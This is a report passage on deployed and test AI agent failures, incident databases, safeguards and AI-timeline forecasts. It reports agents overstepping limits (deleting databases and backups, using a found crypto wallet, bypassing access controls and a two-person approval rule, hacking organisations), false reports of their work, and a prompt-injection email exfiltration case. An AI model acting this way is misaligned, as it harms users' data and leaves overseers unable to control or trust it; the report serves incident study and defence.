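Railway later recovered the data. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that deletions made on Railway's website took effect after 48 hours, but an older route used by software deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route. Crane complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular jobs. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, but that Railway hadn't made it obvious which one to pick.

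Some commenters blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Information Age reported that Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". For an agent that can read files and run commands, there is little difference between being given access and finding it, because the agent can use the permissions of every password it can find.

### Incidents found months later

Models that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. OpenAI then set up a public page of its agents' misbehaviour, which listed 19 incidents by mid-October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

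In one incident, on 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and used it to make a payment its task required. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then concluded that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

In another incident, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automated grader marked some of the model's answers correct, so training could have rewarded the behaviour. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, improved its grading, and extended its monitoring to all such runs. These incidents happened during tests rather than customer use, but the agents were acting on real systems.

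### Sorting the failures by cause

| Cause | Operator | Replit | PocketOS | OpenAI's wallet case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misread or exceeded its instructions | Bought eggs when asked to find them | Made changes during a freeze | Deleted data without a request to do so | Spent money without permission |
| Too much access | Stored credit cards | Live database | Token for the whole account | Wallet it had found |
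| No effective check before the action | Didn't ask for confirmation | Nothing enforced the freeze | Railway deleted at once | The payment went through |
| False report | Total too low | Said recovery was impossible | None described | None described |
| Prompt injection | No | No | No | No |

All four failures had several causes, and removing one might have prevented the damage. The companies had the most control over access and checks. Instructions were less dependable, in these cases and in others. According to Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form despite instructions not to.

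Excessive access also contributed to a 2025 outage at Amazon. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated permissions and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. The agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

Backups don't protect data if the agent can delete them too, as happened at PocketOS and, earlier in 2026, at the education site DataTalks.Club. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes how Claude Code deleted DataTalks.Club's live systems and backups while moving the site to a new server.

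An agent's own explanation of a failure is poor evidence of its cause. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and the PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken, which Crane called a confession. A model can list those rules accurately because they are in its prompt. But it writes the explanation afterwards, when a user demands one, and a plausible account of its motives may be unrelated to the computation that produced the action.

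### Prompt injection

An attacker can also cause a failure by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a bug report. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send private data to an outsider without the user clicking on anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classes this case as a demonstration because no customer is known to have been harmed. Willison noted a similar demonstration against Operator in 2025.

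The weakness comes from the agent loop, which passes the developer's rules, the user's request and the results of tool calls to the model as one sequence of tokens. Labels can mark where each part came from, but they are tokens too. Training makes the model likely to follow the labels, but nothing in the network stops text on a web page from influencing the next action.

Databases once had a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because the same network interprets both instructions and data.

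Developers can train models to ignore suspicious instructions and add filters to catch them, but these defences only make attacks less likely to succeed. If a defence stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Agents also can't ignore every instruction they read, because a programmer may ask an agent to install a program by following its documentation. The agent then has to work out which instructions in the document serve the programmer's purpose, and an attacker can write instructions that appear to serve it.

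A more dependable approach is to limit what a deceived agent can do. An agent that reads email from strangers can't leak a customer list it has no access to.

### Counting incidents

Several groups now collect reports of agent failures. Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, drew their cases from two general databases of AI incidents. METR compiled its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, for a report on the risks of the most advanced models. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory. Its researchers Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs argue in *Scheming in the wild* (2026) that such monitoring is needed because behaviour seen in tests may not occur in real use.

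| Collection | What it counts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kumar and colleagues | Public disclosures from 2022 to 2026 that involve an agent feature such as tool use or delegated access, each with a source and a supporting quotation | 487 |
| Wang and colleagues | Failures of deployed agents that harmed people using or encountering them | 695 |
| METR | Cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention | 44 |
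| Loss of Control Observatory | Posts on X about AI systems that escaped control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully | Over 1,600 in 2026 |

The totals differ partly because the studies use different definitions. Wang and colleagues include low-autonomy systems such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love for a journalist in 2023. Of Kumar and colleagues' 487 records, 285 are vulnerabilities or demonstrations that researchers disclosed, and only five of these involved real harm. The other 202 cover attacks and failures in actual use, and 179 of them involved real harm.

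All four collections are incomplete. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title across two databases and found 20 in one and 16 in the other, with only six in both. If incidents had entered the databases independently, this overlap would imply a total of about 53, of which 30 were recorded. The true number is probably higher, because well-publicised incidents are more likely to appear in both databases, and neither can include a failure that nobody made public.

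Companies that disclose more can look worse. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, but it warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more serious incidents. An agent that hid what it did would be less likely to appear in the catalogue.

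The rise in reports is hard to interpret. The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double June's figure, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Eastern Eye (2026) notes that the count depends on someone noticing a failure and posting about it on X, and that most of the posts come from software developers. Agents may have behaved worse in July, but more people were probably using them, and the Hugging Face breach that month may have prompted more people to post.

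### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

One incident shows that a failure is possible. To estimate how often it happens, researchers also need to know how many runs ended without trouble. Kumar and colleagues' registry records real harm in 24% of the cases in which a generative AI agent acted, but this is a share of reported cases, not of all runs. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the share to 40%.

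Companies rarely publish how many runs they checked for incidents, but Anthropic has. According to PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), the company found three incidents of its models hacking organizations in more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000. Anthropic later found a fourth in transcripts the first review had missed, then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. This rate is much lower mainly because the wider search included many runs that had nothing to do with hacking. Neither rate measures how often a model would attack a real system if it had the opportunity.

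Outsiders can't easily find out how often deployed agents fail. In September 2026, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained in a letter that Anthropic hadn't answered a question about how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their permitted environment. Cross cites a survey by Salt Security, a security company, in which nearly half of respondents said an agent had taken an unauthorised action in the past year. That figure includes suspected cases and counts organisations with at least one incident, so it doesn't measure the share of runs that went wrong.

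Researchers can estimate how often an agent fails in a particular situation by recreating it and running the agent many times, as in the reliability tests that count rule violations. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) takes this approach with real incidents. The estimate applies only to the models, instructions and permissions tested.

### Safeguards

After these failures, companies mostly changed the software around the model. Crane's explanation is that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

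**Sandboxes** are isolated environments in which an agent can work without reaching live systems. Replit's separate development database provides part of this isolation. A sandbox works only if it is fully isolated, and Anthropic's four incidents happened in test environments that turned out to have internet access.

**Restricted credentials** limit the damage when an agent reaches a live system. A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, even if the agent had attempted it. Developers have to set up separate permissions for each job, which takes time, and keep more powerful passwords out of files the agent can read.

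Human approval matters most for actions that can't be reversed, such as sending an email or a payment. The service or scaffold should enforce it, because Operator's safeguard failed when the model acted without confirmation. People can also approve requests without reading them properly, particularly when there are many, and experienced Claude Code users often approve actions automatically.

In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 8% of cases involving agents that needed approval led to real harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous ones. This is only weak support for requiring approval, because just two of the cases in the approval group came from actual use, and the rest are mostly researchers' findings, which rarely involve harm. Wang and colleagues identified 12 types of failure and found all of them at both low and high autonomy. They argue that users need options between approving every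 step and handing over the whole task.

Delays and backups make some mistakes reversible. Railway's 48-hour delay gives a customer time to cancel a deletion, but it doesn't help with leaked data or a false report to the police.

Companies can also draw on published guidance. Kumar and colleagues classify their incidents using a list of ten agent security risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. They also point to MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and to frameworks from NIST, the US standards agency, on managing AI risks and defending models against attack. All of this guidance is voluntary, and only the OWASP list is specifically about agents. In November 2026, banking and industry sources said some US banks were also putting stricter controls on their agents, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models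 escaping safeguards* (2026).

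## Forecasts: where the field is heading

The controls that banks and software companies need for their agents depend on how capable agents will be in a year or two. Forecasters' timelines differ by more than a decade. Some expect AI to take over the work of AI researchers in 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. Several earlier forecasts can now be at least partly checked.

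### Forecasts that have come due

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". A year later, *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) counted this among the industry's failed forecasts, but restated it as a stronger claim about "fully autonomous AIs". Altman's original forecast looks early rather than wrong, at least for programming. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per developer doubled, but much of the rise came in early 2026. There is less evidence of change in other kinds of work. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* (2026) explains that the reasoning models of 2025 got much better at maths, logic and coding, but the gains did not carry over to tasks such as booking a flight or organising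 an event.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted a "decade of agents" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He meant agents that could replace an employee or an intern, and thought the agents of the time weren't intelligent enough, used computers badly and couldn't remember what people told them. Computer use has improved quickly since then, and OpenAI announced its automated "research intern" within a year of the interview. Memory has improved less, since agents still rely largely on notes and summaries to carry information between sessions. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but still argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models' poor ability to learn holds back their productivity.

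Gartner forecast in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. There is no public count of projects started and cancelled, so it may never be clear whether the forecast was right. Growing revenue doesn't refute it, because the industry would still grow if 45 of 100 companies cancelled their projects and the other 55 spent ten times as much. The August fall in companies' willingness to let agents change live systems without review fits Gartner's concern about risk, but companies can restrict an agent without cancelling the project.

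On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published more precise forecasts for the end of that year in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

| Measure | Median forecast (20th to 80th percentile) | Latest figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest 50% time horizon reported by METR | 24 hours (15 to about 40) | 27 hours, in November |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | 169 | 161, in August |
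| Annualised December revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion ($60 billion to $300 billion) | About $67 billion for Anthropic alone, from its third quarter |

Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, half the forecast for December. In a follow-up in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the January forecasts for software much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours in November. If it kept growing at the recent rate, it would reach about 35 hours by 31 December, so the January forecast looks much better than Cotra's later guess. The comparison is a little unfair, because METR has changed its tasks and Cotra was guessing at a horizon that METR might not be able to measure.

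Cotra also listed five things that AI systems would probably still be unable to do by the end of 2026, and expected to be right about roughly four of them. One was writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. The proofs by OpenAI and PSI make that prediction look wrong, although OpenAI's staff helped coordinate its agents. Another was organising a typical 100-guest wedding, and no public test has settled whether an agent could do this.

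Cotra gave full automation of AI research a 10% chance. By Cotra's definition, research is fully automated if the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. According to METR's investigation, Anthropic had not reached that point by October.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

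According to one analysis, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
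| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Agents could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life".

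Outsiders can't check the central conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

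The public evidence supports some acceleration, but an acceleration of 1.4 times has quite different implications from one of 1.9 times. A second company's data would help, as would tests on work that has no clear right answer.

### The case for rapid automation

Forecasters who expect rapid automation extrapolate the growth in time horizons, and some think task length will soon stop being much of an obstacle. Cotra argues that most year-long projects are really collections of shorter tasks, so agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to run much larger projects, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

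According to METR's assessment, AI may also be speeding up its own improvement already. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers must be improving algorithms to double the overall pace of AI progress, which comes from both more training compute and better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must be three times as fast as before. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, it must be 2.5 times as fast.

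Algorithmic progress in turn needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally:

progress in algorithms ∝ (labour × experiment compute)^½.

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, effective labour must grow by the square of the speedup. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a speedup of 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. The figure today may be closer to 10, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

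The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the exponent. For algorithms to advance 2.5 times as fast, labour has to rise 21-fold if the exponent is 0.3, 6.3-fold if it is 0.5, and 3.7-fold if it is 0.7. Self-reports are also unreliable, as METR's 2025 trial with programmers showed.

The AI Futures Project, a research group, has drawn the most specific conclusions. In *AI 2027*, a scenario its members published in April 2025, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the group's own review, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the group put this at 70% to 90%.

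In August the group also described a simple way to forecast an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Suppose AI makes programmers *u* times as productive, and *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months. The time until *u* reaches a target *U* is

*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)].

Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates were *u* = 2, *d* = 5 and *U* = 20, which give 21 months, or about May 2028. Raising *u* to 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April, moves the date to September 2027. Lowering it to 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, moves the date to early 2030. Uncertainty about how much AI helps today shifts the date by more than two years, even if everyone agrees on the trend.

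METR's assessment brought the forecasts forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much speedup by November. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. At that point, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

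| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Their full model, matched to the 1.7-times speedup | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research work it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speedup gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 |

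The five results aren't independent, because the first relies on METR's estimate, which comes from Anthropic's data, and several others also use data from Anthropic. The group wrote quickly and warned that the models might contain errors, but thought these were unlikely to change the main conclusions.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks that, if nothing slows development, there is a one-in-three chance that within a year there will be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

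Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims that these forecasts tend to combine. One is that AI will soon automate AI research. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Davidson thinks the assessment strongly supports the first claim but only moderately supports the second, which needs a feedback loop with three links:

1. Better models must supply much more research labour. Recent experience makes this link look stronger than Davidson had thought.
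2. More labour must produce more research even if computing power doesn't grow any faster. A doubling of the pace has already happened without this limit stopping it, but a shortage of compute for experiments could still matter later.
3. More research must keep producing better models, even as the easier discoveries run out. The evidence here has improved only slightly.

If any link is too weak, AI could automate research without causing an intelligence explosion. Even then, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

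### The case for slower change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, set out the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small. They argue that inventions change the economy only as people find uses for them and organisations adapt, which has usually taken decades. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the buildings to suit them.

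Rapid progress on benchmarks does not refute the argument, which concerns what happens afterwards. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) acknowledges that the framework holds unless some discontinuity occurs, for instance through AI improving itself. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

In a later note on Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan explains why automating research tasks need not make research much faster. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need people and deliver software only moderately faster. Agents can do any task that people understand well enough to specify. People still do the work between those tasks, such as deciding what to ask for and whether a result matters. This work is hard to define, and it limits the overall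 speed once everything else is fast. Demirer and colleagues found something similar on GitHub, where commits grew much more than releases.

Narayanan also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and so pursues similar ideas. Progress is hard to recognise as it happens, so a company may end up maximising something easier to count.

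The comparison with ordinary software is imperfect, because a software company has to wait for customers to adopt its product, while an AI company can use a better model for its own research the day training finishes. Anthropic's pace has also already risen, which Davidson takes as evidence against the view that a shortage of compute makes extra labour nearly useless. Narayanan could reply that METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which agents should automate first.

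Judgment is central to the disagreement. METR's staff didn't consider any agent-designed evaluation good enough to use, although the designs were improving. On the other side, the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched experts at choosing promising research, on tasks with checkable answers. Those choices may be easier to learn than a research director's because the answers can be checked.

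Reliability is a further obstacle, and Naam objects that extrapolated time horizons far exceed what agents achieve on real research tasks.

Erdil expects slower progress than Kokotajlo. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil still expects that by next year, AI systems will be able to beat any computer game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The two agreed that their probabilities aren't hugely different, and that governments need a workable plan in either case.

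### How much autonomy to build

Both forecasts treat greater autonomy as inevitable. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face treat it as a choice. They argue that the risks to people grow as people give up more control. An error in a chatbot's answer does little until someone acts on it, but an agent can act on its own error. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems. They recommend systems that leave people some control.

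Their scale of autonomy puts systems that create and run new code at the top. Read literally, this includes ordinary coding agents, even one confined to a sandbox with no access to anything valuable. They worry mainly about systems that exceed the limits people set, but this example shows that a system's permissions can matter more than its autonomy. Human control can also become a formality. Neither objection refutes their basic point that a mistake is easier to stop if someone has to act before it takes effect.

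Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes a different kind of system, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes one part that would generate theories to explain the available data and another that would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty, so the system would consider many explanations instead of committing to one. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

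One objection is that anyone could turn such a system into an agent. A user could ask which action would best achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. An ordinary scaffold could automate this loop, and companies would have a reason to build one because customers pay to have work done.

Bengio and colleagues also propose using the system in a way that doesn't require everyone else to give up agents. It could act as a guardrail, estimating the probability that an agent's next action will cause serious harm and blocking the action if that probability is above a threshold. The estimates would have to be accurate in unfamiliar situations. On a long task, the guardrail would need to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each action. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is about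 10%.

Some forecasters from the other two groups also want limits. Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control. He also thinks a closed loop in which AI improves itself is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow the improvement of its models so that safety measures could catch up.

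### What would tell the first two views apart

Kokotajlo puts the probability of an intelligence explosion by 2029 at 50%, and Erdil puts it at 20%. What happens by then will be only limited evidence about whose forecast was better. If there is an explosion, the evidence will favour Kokotajlo's forecast by a factor of 2.5, and if there isn't, it will favour Erdil's by a factor of 1.6.

The growth rate of capabilities during 2027 is more informative. If AI's contribution compounds, Anthropic's pace should rise well beyond twice the old rate, even if computing power grows no faster. If people or experiments are the bottleneck, the pace should level off or fall back. Anthropic has published enough for outsiders to track part of this, but the same pattern at OpenAI or Google would be much stronger evidence. A single large jump would be weak evidence, because a new training method could cause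 one without a feedback loop.

Narayanan also expects the share of research tasks that agents complete to approach 100%, so a rise in that share wouldn't show which view is right. The views differ on whether people would then stop limiting the pace. Companies' hiring offers a clue, because a company with a superhuman AI researcher should have little reason to compete for human ones, though it might keep them for oversight.

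Tests of judgment and reliability could give earlier evidence. The case for rapid automation would get stronger if METR began using evaluations designed by agents, or if OpenAI's agents reached 80% success on tasks that take its researchers several hours. October's figures imply that the agents reached that rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes. If these measures barely improved while benchmark scores kept rising, the case for slower automation would get stronger.

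Figures on software releases and company productivity would test Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how organisations adapt, but they would be a weak test of Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027. AI could automate research inside a few companies long before a hospital or an insurer changes how it works. A deliberate slowdown would make the forecast even harder to test, because it assumes there won't be one.
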